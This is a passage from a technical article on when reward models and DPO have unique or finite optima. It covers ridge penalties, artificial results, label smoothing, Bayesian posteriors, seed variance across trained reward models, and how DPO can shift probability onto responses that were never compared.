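This gives gaps of 2.13 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 3.91 at $\lambda = 0.01$, or chances of 89% and 98% that A wins again. Adding half a win for each response instead makes the record 1.5 to 0.5 and the gap $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, a chance of 75%. The choice strongly affects a language model trained on the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the three gaps multiply the odds of A against B by about 1.7 billion, $10^{17}$ and 59,000, respectively.

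The penalty matters much less when people have disagreed often enough. For seven wins out of ten, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers the gap only from 0.85 to 0.83. Awkwardly, a response that won its only comparison still leads by more than one that won seven out of ten.

When the reward model uses features, the optimum that a penalty selects also depends on the features' units. In the three comparisons where the response with a worked example was always longer, the data determined only the sum of the two weights. A very weak penalty makes each weight 0.35. If the developer records length in units a tenth as large, the difference in length becomes 10 instead of 1, and the same penalty gives the example a weight of 0.007 and attributes nearly all of the reward difference to length. The optimum is unique in both cases, but the change of units reduces the predicted advantage of a short response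 with an example over an equally short one without by a factor of about 50.

A developer can choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They fit the scores on nine tenths of the comparisons, compute the likelihood of the rest, repeat this for each tenth and keep the penalty with the best total. Glickman (2026) did this in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* for the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season. The unpenalized estimate existed and put the Milwaukee Brewers 1.365 points above the Colorado Rockies. The chosen ridge penalty reduced that lead to 0.820 and Milwaukee's estimated chance of beating Colorado from 80% to 69%.

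Cross-validation works poorly for choosing the penalty's strength where a penalty is most needed. If A won all ten comparisons, every held-out result is another win for A, so cross-validation favours the weakest penalty tested. Glickman warns that small or highly separated data may not contain enough information to tune the penalty, and suggests using expert judgment or a specified prior instead.

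### What other devices guarantee

Several other methods control the scores, but they do not all solve the same problem. The table lists what each method guarantees for Bradley-Terry comparisons when each response has its own score.

| Change to the fit | Finite optimum for any data? | At most one set of gaps? | Fixes the shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty on every score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
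| Artificial results against a fixed reference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial results between every pair | Yes | Yes | No |
| Label smoothing or soft targets | Yes | If comparisons link all responses | No |
| Upper limit on the size of scores | Yes | If comparisons link all responses | Not in general |
| Margin subtracted from the gap | No | If comparisons link all responses | No |
| Penalty on the mean reward of each pair | Not for a lone pair | Among compared responses | Yes |

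**Artificial results.** Glickman's "pseudo-games" add $\delta$ wins in each direction between every pair, which makes any data strongly connected. (Yan's version, which adds them only to pairs that met, gives a unique optimum only if the comparison graph is connected.) A developer can set $\delta$ by deciding what one win should mean. If it should imply a probability $q$ of winning again, then

$$q = \frac{1+\delta}{1+2\delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{1-q}{2q-1},$$

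so $q = 0.99$ requires $\delta = 1/98$. Glickman's "phantom player" is an imaginary opponent with a score of zero, against which each real competitor has $\rho$ wins and $\rho$ losses. In the baseball data cross-validation selected $\rho = 40$, or 80 artificial games per team alongside 162 real ones, and a lead of 0.887 for Milwaukee.

Adding artificial results between every pair of responses makes the gap between two responses depend on which others are included, while adding them against a phantom opponent does not. If A has beaten B once and $\delta = 1/2$, artificial results between every pair give a gap of 1.10, which falls to 0.84 when we add a response C that has no real comparisons. A phantom opponent with $\rho = 1/2$ gives 1.51 with or without C. Whelan requires a prior to have this invariance, treat all teams alike, treat wins and losses symmetrically, and be a proper distribution.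 The Gaussian prior and the phantom opponent meet all four requirements, but artificial results between every pair fail the invariance requirement. This is a disadvantage for reward models, where prompts may have different numbers of responses.

**Label smoothing.** This method counts each observed preference as $1-\varepsilon$ of a win and $\varepsilon$ of a loss. The loss for a winner's lead of $d$ becomes

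$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-d) = -\log\sigma(d) + \varepsilon d,$$

which is the usual loss plus a charge on the lead. Every compared pair now has part-wins in both directions, so a finite optimum always exists. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a response that always wins leads by $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, whether it has won once or a thousand times. For seven wins out of ten the gap is 0.66 instead of 0.85, and more data in the same proportions never correct it. The effect of a fixed ridge penalty, by contrast, fades as such data accumulate.

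**Soft targets and margins.** *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) replaces the target of 1 with $\sigma(\gamma m)$, where $m$ is the difference between the two responses' ratings and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. A pair compared once then has a fitted gap of exactly $\gamma m$. The ratings supply information that a bare preference lacks, but they do not supply the scale, which depends on $\gamma$. Kim and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ for accuracy on held-out preferences, but doubling every gap would leave that accuracy unchanged.

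Other methods put a margin inside the logistic function, with the loss $-\log\sigma(d-m)$. This only shifts the curve to the right, so the loss for a response that always wins still keeps falling as its lead grows, and there is no finite optimum. Where a finite optimum already existed, the margin widens the reward gap. With $m = 1$, the gap is 1.43 for a response that wins seven comparisons out of ten.

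If every score must lie between −5 and 5, fitting A's single win over B gives a gap of 10, the largest allowed. A penalty on mean reward, such as $(r_A + r_B)^2$, doesn't limit the gap for this pair, because $r_A$ can rise while $r_B$ falls by the same amount. If people also compared both with C, penalising all three pairwise sums does limit the gaps, because the sums are all zero only when all three scores are zero. The penalty that RLHF later applies for moving away from the starting model acts on the policy, so it cannot create an optimum for the reward fit. Early stopping leaves finite scores, but they depend on when training ends.

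### Results for regularised reward models

Recent experiments mostly measure accuracy, meaning how often a reward model ranks the better response higher. *GRAM* (2025) reports it for a generative reward model, which expresses its preference as text. On the RewardBench test, accuracy was 82.1% without label smoothing, 82.5% with standard label smoothing and 83.6% with the paper's own version. These gains are modest. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the reward gaps between responses, so doubling every gap would leave it unchanged.

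*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the penalty on the squared sum of the preferred and rejected rewards, with weights from 0 to 0.1, on a 7-billion-parameter model and about 200,000 preference pairs, but left it out of the default recipe. This omission matters little for whether an optimum exists, because for separate pairs the penalty only fixes the shift.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, learned margins from judgments about which of two preferences was stronger. They used the fitted gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger. Training became unstable because these margins had no upper limit, so the researchers had to clip them. They trained language models of 3 and 8 billion parameters with DPO on the UltraFeedback data, using six random seeds and deriving the judgments from the dataset's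 ratings. For the smaller model, one way of sampling the judgments raised test accuracy by about 8 percentage points over the nearest baseline. Another way had lower accuracy, but its fitted gaps correlated better with the differences in ratings. A developer who selects a regulariser by accuracy may therefore get worse values for the gaps that RLHF uses.

"Regularised" can also refer to a penalty for scoring paraphrases differently, as in *reWordBench* (2025). The reward model trained this way lost less accuracy when its inputs were reworded, and a language-model judge preferred the outputs it helped select. But the penalty does not increase when the scores of response A and its paraphrase rise together, so A's lead over response B can still grow without limit.

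### A posterior instead of a point estimate

A Bayesian can keep the whole posterior distribution instead of looking for its maximum. This distribution always exists if the prior is proper. In the example of one win, independent normal priors with variance 10 (equivalent to $\lambda = 0.1$) give the gap a posterior mean of 3.32 and a standard deviation of 3.00. The posterior probability that B is the better response is 12%. The probability that A wins again is 83% when averaged over the posterior, compared with 89% at the mode.

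This describes the uncertainty better than a single gap does, but it depends on the prior at least as much. Raising the prior variance to 100 increases the posterior mean from 3.32 to 11.2, while the mode increases only from 2.13 to 3.91.

Exact posteriors take a lot of computation for large models. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a common shortcut for linear rewards with a Gaussian prior. The shortcut approximates the posterior by a normal distribution centred on the posterior mode, with a spread determined by the curvature there. For one win, this Laplace approximation has a mean of 2.13 and a standard deviation of 2.63, and it gives a 21% chance that B is better, compared with 12% under the exact posterior. The approximation needs a finite mode, so the prior has to be included when fitting the reward. If ordinary maximum-likelihood training gives an infinite estimate, applying the approximation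 afterwards doesn't fix it.

In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), the model outputs both a preference probability and a measure of confidence in it. A penalty for departing from a prior keeps the best probability away from 0 and 1, and the loss for each comparison has a unique minimum. The paper presents this as a guarantee against over-optimisation of the reward model. However, the proof treats the two outputs as free parameters, so it does not show that the network's weights have a unique optimum.

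### Collecting comparisons that secure a finite fit

More data can remove the need for a penalty if they include the missing wins. Suppose one person ranks four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst. A single win by D over A would complete a cycle and make the data strongly connected. Three wins, by B over A, C over B and D over C, would together also make the data strongly connected.

Upsets between distant responses are rare. If the true Bradley-Terry gap is $g$, the weaker response needs $1 + e^g$ comparisons on average to win once. With gaps of 1.42 between neighbours, D needs about 72 comparisons to beat A, whereas all three upsets between neighbours take about 15 in total. Comparing neighbours takes fewer comparisons on average than comparing A with D directly if each response beats the next with odds of more than 2 to 1, and more if the odds are lower.

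Repeating an easy pair therefore seldom helps, because the favourite will probably win again, which leaves the data separated. Even when an optimum exists, a comparison that the favourite wins 94.5% of the time adds only about a fifth as much curvature as an evenly matched one.

For a linear reward, the new comparison has to contradict the direction that separates the data. If people have always rejected insulting responses, as in the earlier example, more pairs that differ only in the insult would probably give the same result. Pairing a correct but insulting answer with a polite but wrong one would be more useful. If people prefer the insulting answer even once, and the other comparisons already determine the remaining weights, the fitted penalty for insults becomes finite.

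A posterior can guide the choice of pairs more generally. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) proposes a Laplace approximation for the final part of the reward model (about 512 parameters) and uses the resulting uncertainty to decide which comparisons to request.

Collecting data until an upset occurs also introduces bias. If C's true chance of beating A is 5.5% and a developer repeats the comparison until C wins once, C's share of wins will average about 17%, because the record always ends with a win for C. Fixing the number of comparisons in advance removes this bias, but C may then never win, which makes the gap infinite again.

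## Do neural reward models have a unique optimum?

The weights of a neural reward model never have a unique optimum, and often have no finite optimum. Many settings of the weights give exactly the same rewards, which is harmless. But very different rewards can also fit the same preference data equally well, so the rewards a developer gets depend on the starting weights and on when training stops.

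### Weights, training scores and the whole reward function

Uniqueness can hold or fail for the weights, for the scores of the training responses, or for the reward function on all possible responses. For example, a network with two weights can have unique optimal scores but many optimal weights. Let each response have one feature $x$, equal to 1 for A and 0 for B, and let the reward be $u\max(0, vx)$. If $v$ is positive, A's reward exceeds B's by $uv$. When A wins seven of ten comparisons, the likelihood is highest at a gap of about 0.85, so any positive $u$ and $v$ whose product equals that gap are optimal.

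The weights (2, 0.42) and (0.42, 2) both reach the maximum log-likelihood of −6.11. Halfway between them, both weights are 1.21, the gap is 1.47 and the log-likelihood is −6.48. The log-likelihood is therefore not concave in the weights, although it is concave in the gap. Gradient ascent can also get stuck below the maximum. If $v$ starts out negative, both responses score 0 and small changes to either weight have no effect, so the log-likelihood stays at −6.93.

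Larger networks have many more equivalent weight settings. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 512 units can be ordered in about $10^{1166}$ ways, and there is no need to choose between them because they all give the same rewards.

The optimal reward function may not be unique, even when the scores on the training responses are. Adding a second hidden unit to the small network makes the reward $u\max(0,vx) + w\max(0,x-1)$. The new term is zero for both A and B, so $w$ doesn't affect their scores and the data cannot determine it. A new response C with $x=2$ has reward $1.69+w$ at the optimum, so it scores above A if $w$ is 0 but below B if $w$ is −3.

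### What unlimited data would determine

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, strictly between 0 and 1. With unlimited comparisons of this pair, the likelihood is maximized only when the reward gap, A's reward minus B's, is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the true rewards give every compared pair its best gap at once. A network flexible enough to represent those rewards therefore has one best gap for each compared pair. Gaps add up along chains of comparisons, so the gap between any two responses linked by a chain is also unique.

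*Mind the Gap* (2026) gives this result and concludes that the best scoring function is the true reward. This is right only up to a constant for each prompt, as Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) make explicit in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*.

For nearly all responses, the reward comes from how the network generalises, not from comparisons that include them. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so unlimited sampling would in principle link all the responses to a prompt through comparisons. But a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 1/2, turns up about once in $10^{30}$ samples.

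Training can determine the constants that the likelihood leaves free. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) found that a prompt's average reward can be predicted from the prompt, which would be impossible if the constants were arbitrary. The paper speculates that training on many prompts with few responses each pushes a network towards a common scale, or that refusals score low on every prompt.

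### Most responses appear in one comparison

Real preference datasets are very sparse. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the typical case as $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, with each response compared once. It contrasts this with a public leaderboard that compared 130 language models 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. The leaderboard can fit a separate, unconstrained score for each model. In the reward dataset, no two pairs share a response, and each pair has one winner and one loser, so fitting a separate score for each response would push the score gap in every pair to infinity. The same happens if only one person ranks the responses to each prompt.

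A network can still have a finite optimum, because it uses the same weights for all prompts and people's choices on one prompt may conflict with their choices on another. Whether they conflict enough to rule out separation depends on the network's flexibility. If a developer trains only a final linear layer on 4,096 fixed features, Cover's formula implies that separation is extremely unlikely with 50,000 preferences chosen by coin toss. People's real preferences are more predictable, which makes separation more likely, but a unique finite optimum is still at least plausible. If the developer trains all the layers, the network may be able to fit every label.

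If a neural reward model can score every preferred response above the rejected one, there is no optimum. Suppose some weights put every preferred response at least 1 point above the rejected one. Multiplying the final layer by 10 makes every gap at least 10 points, and the total loss on 50,000 comparisons is then at most 2.3. Multiplying it by 20 brings the loss down to at most about 0.0001. The loss approaches zero as the multiplier grows but never reaches it.

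Contradictory labels for the same pair keep the loss above zero, but it may still have no minimum at finite weights. If two people disagree about one pair, the network can give both responses equal scores, and scaling up the final layer then leaves that gap at zero while all the other gaps grow. Fitting every label is also undesirable, because people often disagree, and a model that predicted every recorded choice with near certainty would be fitting a lot of noise.

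### What selects the fitted reward

When several rewards fit the data equally well, the one that training reaches depends partly on the starting weights. For a linear reward, for example, the gradient is a weighted sum of the feature differences $z_n$, so gradient descent never changes the component of the weights orthogonal to every $z_n$.

In the three earlier comparisons, the response with a worked example was always the longer one, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights, which is $\ln 2$. Gradient descent ends at (0.35, 0.35) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (3.35, −2.65) if it starts from (3, −3). Both solutions fit the data equally well, but when two responses are equally short and only one has an example, the first solution gives that response a 59% chance of winning and the second gives it 97%.

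The stopping time matters most if the data are separated, because the gaps then keep growing as long as training continues. Banerjee and colleagues note that developers usually train reward models for only a few epochs (passes through the data), so training often ends well before the loss approaches zero.

Gradient descent is biased toward particular separating solutions. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a linear model with logistic loss on separable data, the weights grow without limit but their direction converges to the one with the largest margin. For weights of a given length, this direction makes the smallest gap as large as possible. This happens because, late in training, a comparison with gap $d$ contributes about $e^{-d}$ to the loss, so the comparisons with the smallest gaps dominate the gradient.

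The weights converge to this direction very slowly. Suppose there are two comparisons, with feature differences (1, 0) and (0, 2). The largest margin requires the first weight to be twice the second, which makes the two gaps equal. If training starts from zero and takes very small steps, the ratio of the first weight to the second is 1.53 when the number of steps times the step size reaches 100, and 1.82 when it reaches a million. Meanwhile, the first weight grows from 4.6 to 13.8. A developer who stops early therefore gets weights whose ratio is still below 2 and whose scale depends on when training stopped.

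The theorem does not cover a typical neural reward model. It assumes a reward that is linear in fixed features, but fine-tuning changes the features as well. For a network, maximising the margin is a non-convex problem that can have several solutions. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, while developers tend to use Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. In the theory of very wide networks, features barely change, so the networks behave almost like linear models. But Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that such a theorem may explain convergence at large width without explaining how networks learn features.

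Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, corresponds to a ridge penalty on the weights. As with free scores, the penalty guarantees that a best setting exists, but here it doesn't make that setting unique, since swapping hidden units leaves the penalty unchanged. In the two-weight network, the smallest penalty for a gap of $d$ is $\lambda d$, reached by setting both weights to $\sqrt d$. The ridge penalty on the weights therefore acts as a penalty proportional to the gap, exactly like label smoothing with $\varepsilon = \lambda$.

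In practice, training may end before weight decay has much effect. With a step size of $10^{-5}$ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, 10,000 steps shrink an otherwise unused weight by only 1% from its starting value.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Convergence theorems for deep reward models show that, with enough comparisons, a network that fits well enough must predict preferences nearly correctly. Two such networks would then have similar reward gaps on typical pairs, whatever their weights. The theorems do not require a single best set of weights.

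Sun and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a network whose input is a fixed embedding of the prompt and response, a list of $d$ numbers. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, that true preference probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1, and that the network is sparse with all weights between −1 and 1. They also assume that training gets close to the global minimum of the loss. The error in the predicted probabilities then goes to zero, and so does the error in the reward gaps on most of the embedding space, though the bound is looser for pairs in which one response is strongly preferred.

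The guarantee says little about datasets of realistic size. The main factor in the bound shrinks as

$$n^{-q/(q+d)}, \qquad q = (1+a)s,$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $s$ measures the smoothness of the reward and $a$ measures how rare extreme probabilities are. With $s=2$, $a=1$ and an embedding of 2,048 numbers, a million comparisons reduce this factor by less than 3%. The bound also contains $\log^2 n$, which makes it increase with $n$ until $n$ exceeds about $10^{445}$. Real embeddings may vary in far fewer than 2,048 directions, which would make learning easier, but the theorem doesn't use this.

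Sun and colleagues summarise their result as convergence to the true reward up to an additive constant, but the constant can differ from prompt to prompt unless people also compare responses to different prompts.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, cover Bradley-Terry, Thurstone and other log-concave comparison models. They assume that the network exactly maximises the likelihood, and do not study optimisation. Their reward is bounded and smooth, and they fix the free constants by making the scores for each prompt sum to zero. They also assume that all prompts share a finite set of responses, with enough comparisons to link the whole set firmly. This suits a choice between a few fixed actions better than open-ended text, where each prompt has its own responses and most appear only once. The linking comparisons are needed because,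 as Luo and colleagues point out, a likelihood close to the best possible does not by itself mean that the rewards are close to the true ones.

With smoothness 2 and 10 input features, the bound on the squared reward error falls as $N^{-1/7}$, ignoring logarithms, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. Halving the bound therefore takes 128 times as many comparisons. The loss from choosing the response with the highest fitted reward is bounded by the cube root of the squared reward error in general, and by nearly the squared error itself if the best response is almost always clearly better than the rest.

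For 16,384 comparisons under the same assumptions, the network in Luo and colleagues' theorem has 48,384 layers and is over a million units wide. In their simulations with that amount of data, they tried 3 to 13 layers and widths from 4 to 4,096. The loss from wrong choices fell as the networks grew and then rose again, and a broad range of sizes did almost equally well. Small networks can evidently work, though the theorem doesn't explain why.

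### More than 12,000 runs, but not a test of uniqueness

Sun and colleagues also compared ways of training reward models in more than 12,000 runs, using six base language models, two datasets and five random seeds. Other reward models simulated human preferences. The main alternative to Bradley-Terry was a classifier that labels each response separately as a winner or a loser and uses its log-odds as the reward.

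When each response has its own free score, the classifier has a different optimum from Bradley-Terry. If A beats B in seven of ten comparisons, the classifier gives A a score of 0.85 and B a score of −0.85, so the gap is twice the Bradley-Terry gap. The classifier needs no constraint to rule out shifting every score by the same constant, because each optimal score depends only on that response's share of wins. But a response that won its only comparison still has no finite optimal score.

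The classifier generally gave better results than Bradley-Terry, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. But the test was to pick the response with the highest reward out of 500, which depends only on the order of the scores and not on the gaps between them, which RLHF uses.

In the same experiments, comparing responses to different prompts improved the reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. Such comparisons can fix the constants between prompts. But if each response still appears only once, the data remain separated when each response has its own free score, so the improvement has to come through the network that the responses share.

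### How far do models trained with different seeds disagree?

Training the same network several times on the same data shows how much the resulting model can vary. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) describes the general problem that two models trained on the same dataset can disagree often if the model class isn't convex and training is random. Random seeds determine the starting values of new weights and the order of the data, among other things.

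Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models with the same data, settings and number of epochs. They then used each model to score the preferred and rejected responses in RewardBench and measured the variance of the scores across the ten models, on a reward scale from 1 to 20.

| RewardBench category | Mean variance of the preferred response's score | Mean variance of the gap | Median variance of the gap |
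|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Chat-hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Much of the variation in the scores is harmless because the models differ largely by constants that cancel within a prompt. If the two scores varied independently and by equal amounts, the variance of the gap between them would be twice that of a single score, or about 8.4 for chat, but it is only 2.37. The gap's standard deviation is still about 1.5 points for chat, compared with 0.3 for reasoning. Because the models nearly agree on reasoning but not on chat, a single figure for a reward model's reliability would be misleading.

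These differences affect the models trained on the rewards. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) used an ensemble of reward models to train GPT-2, a small language model, and judged the results with a larger reward model. Ordinary training had an estimated 29% chance of leaving GPT-2 worse than it started. Penalising changes where the ensemble's rewards were uncertain reduced the chance to 5%.

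Ensembles whose members differ only in the seed used for the final stage of training may still understate the uncertainty, because all the members start from the same pretrained model and can share its errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) built its ensembles this way. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models performed almost equally well on data like their training data, but disagreed on the responses a language model produces after being optimised against a reward. They disagreed considerably more when their base models had been pretrained with different seeds.

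More recent evidence also suggests that the starting model affects the fitted reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from different base models with the same preference data and settings, and found that they kept different value biases. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank the outputs of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even after separating the reward models by training data. These findings are consistent with the linear example, where training doesn't change the starting weights in directions that the comparisons don't test, but training a large network is too complicated for that argument to prove the same result.

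The problem is more visible in robotics and games, where developers often start with a randomly initialised reward network. Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the initial rewards varied greatly with the random seed. They adjusted the network before training so that it gave nearly the same reward in every state. Performance then varied less between runs, although this adjustment doesn't make the optimum unique.

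### Reward models that reason before judging

Some reward models write out their reasoning before they give a score. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, have a language model think about a response and then answer whether it is good. Different passages of reasoning $o$ can lead to different answers, so the strength of response $y$ is the average probability of "Yes":

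$$\bar p(y) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[p(\text{Yes} \mid y, o)\big], \qquad P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{\bar p(y^+)}{\bar p(y^+)+\bar p(y^-)}.$$

The log-likelihood of a preference is therefore $\log \bar p(y^+) - \log(\bar p(y^+)+\bar p(y^-))$. It is still concave in the logarithms of the two averages, which serve as the rewards. But the model computes each average over many passages, and the preference data do not record which passage was right. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, the first term is the winner's score, which is linear. Here it is the logarithm of a sum over passages, which is convex in their log-probabilities, so the log-likelihood need not be concave in them, even without the non-convexity that the network adds.

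A model with two possible passages shows this. It selects the first passage with probability $\sigma(w)$ and the second otherwise. It then outputs "Yes" with probability $\sigma(v)$ after the first and $\sigma(-v)$ after the second. Suppose the rejected response has a fixed 50% chance of "Yes". With $w=v=3$, the preferred response has a 91% chance of "Yes", and the log-likelihood is −0.44. With $w=v=-3$, the passages exchange roles and the result is the same. At $w=v=0$, halfway between these points, the chance is 50% and the log-likelihood is −0.69. Gradient ascent that starts at zero stays there, because neither weight has an effect while the other is zero.

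A common way to handle hidden variables also fails. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. This gives a lower bound for the first term of the log-likelihood but an upper bound for the second, which has a minus sign, so adding the two does not bound the log-likelihood.

Feng and colleagues instead estimate the gradient by sampling four passages per response. Each comparison is weighted by the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong preference, so pairs that the model already predicts well contribute little. (The printed formula for estimating this weight has the winner's probabilities in the numerator, but the derivation requires the loser's.) The estimate approaches the true gradient as the number of samples grows, but even following the true gradient doesn't guarantee a global maximum.

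The method can still work well. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it predicted 81.6% of held-out preferences on mathematics, compared with 77.2% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. Without the weighting, accuracy fell to 62.1%. But reasoning doesn't give the likelihood a finite optimum, because given a single comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as the rejected response's chance of "Yes" falls towards zero.

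## Does training the policy directly on preferences have a unique optimum?

Training the policy directly on preferences usually doesn't have a unique optimum. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the free constant in the rewards, because a language model's probabilities must sum to 1. But its loss doesn't determine how much probability should go to responses that nobody compared. If people always prefer one response in a pair, DPO also drives the probability of the other to zero, however strong the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Two proposed replacements, a squared loss and an energy-based model, have uniqueness theorems, but these assume more than ordinary preference data provide.

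### From the penalised reward to the DPO loss

A policy is a language model viewed as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

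For a given reward, this stage has a unique best policy as long as $Z(x)$ is finite. The solution given earlier is $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

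Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the gap between two responses. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, let

$$h_\pi = \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},$$

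which measures how far the policy has moved the log-odds towards the preferred response. The reward gap is $\beta h_\pi$. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives the DPO loss, the sum of $-\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi)$ over all comparisons. A developer can minimise it by adjusting the language model itself, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### One policy for each class of rewards

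Rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt form a class, and all rewards in a class produce the same policy. Each policy that gives every response some probability comes from exactly one class. The implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the member of that class for which $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = 1$.

Suppose A and B are the only responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2, and A wins seven of ten comparisons. The likelihood is highest when A's implicit reward exceeds B's by about 0.85. With $\beta = 0.1$, only one policy produces that gap, so DPO has a unique optimum here. That policy gives A a probability of 99.98%, and the implicit rewards are about 0.07 for A and −0.78 for B.

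If we add a third response, C, which nobody compared with anything, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/3, the loss still depends only on the odds of A against B, which should be about 4,800 to 1. A policy that gives C a probability of 0.1% and one that gives it 99.9% both reach the minimum, provided they divide the remainder between A and B in that ratio. The implicit reward of C relative to A differs by only 1.38 points between these two policies, because a small $\beta$ turns modest reward differences into large differences in probability.

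If the comparisons divide the responses into $k$ groups with no links between them, the loss does not determine how probability is divided among the groups, which leaves $k-1$ free quantities. With one compared pair per prompt, nearly every possible response lies outside the pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves the corresponding result for unlimited data, that the minimisers must agree with people's true preferences on the pairs people compare. A response with a high true reward may therefore gain nothing if it is absent from the comparisons, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out. In a real language model, its probability does change during training because all responses share the same weights, but that change is determined by the network and not by any preference about the response.

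### Unanimous labels override the penalty

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that affects even the compared responses. If people always prefer A to B, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, as with free scores. The best policy then gives B zero probability for every positive $\beta$, because an infinite gap divided by $\beta$ is still infinite.

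With few comparisons per pair, the labels are often unanimous even if people's preferences are not, and with one comparison they always are.

A reward model fitted by unpenalised maximum likelihood has the same infinite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers underfit the reward model, through regularisation for example, which keeps the gaps finite. The later penalty can then limit how far the policy moves. For example, a ridge penalty of 0.1 gives a fitted gap of 2.13 for a single win. The odds then change by a factor of about 1.7 billion when $\beta$ is 0.1, but by only 8.4 when $\beta$ is 1. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it lacks this protection unless training stops early or the developer changes the loss.

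### Probability can move to responses outside the data

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) analyses the case where every response appears in only one comparison and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. A policy then minimises the DPO loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a positive probability, however small. For example, if A beat B once and nobody compared C, a policy that splits all the probability between A and C has a loss of zero, whether A gets nearly all of it or only one millionth.

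Free scores have no finite optimum on the same data, because a score can't equal minus infinity. A probability can equal zero, so DPO has infinitely many optima if we allow policies with zero probabilities. If we require positive probabilities, as a language model's output layer normally does, DPO has no optimum. The loss can then approach zero while the preferred response's probability also approaches zero. Changing $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches a limit but not which limits it can approach.

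Fisch and colleagues show that gradient descent can take this route, using a bag-of-words model, which draws each word independently. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "good", "bad" and "answer", all equally likely at first, and someone prefers "good answer" to "bad answer". Because "answer" appears in both, training raises the parameter of "good", lowers that of "bad" by the same amount and leaves that of "answer" unchanged. The probability of "good answer" rises from 11% to about 16%, then falls below 1% by the time the parameters of "good" and "bad" reach 5 and −5. At that point, "good good" has a probability of about 99%. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper limit on the preferred response's probability falls throughout such training, but the probability can still rise at first, so stopping early might help. Language models are much more complicated, but several research groups have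 observed preferred responses losing probability during DPO training.

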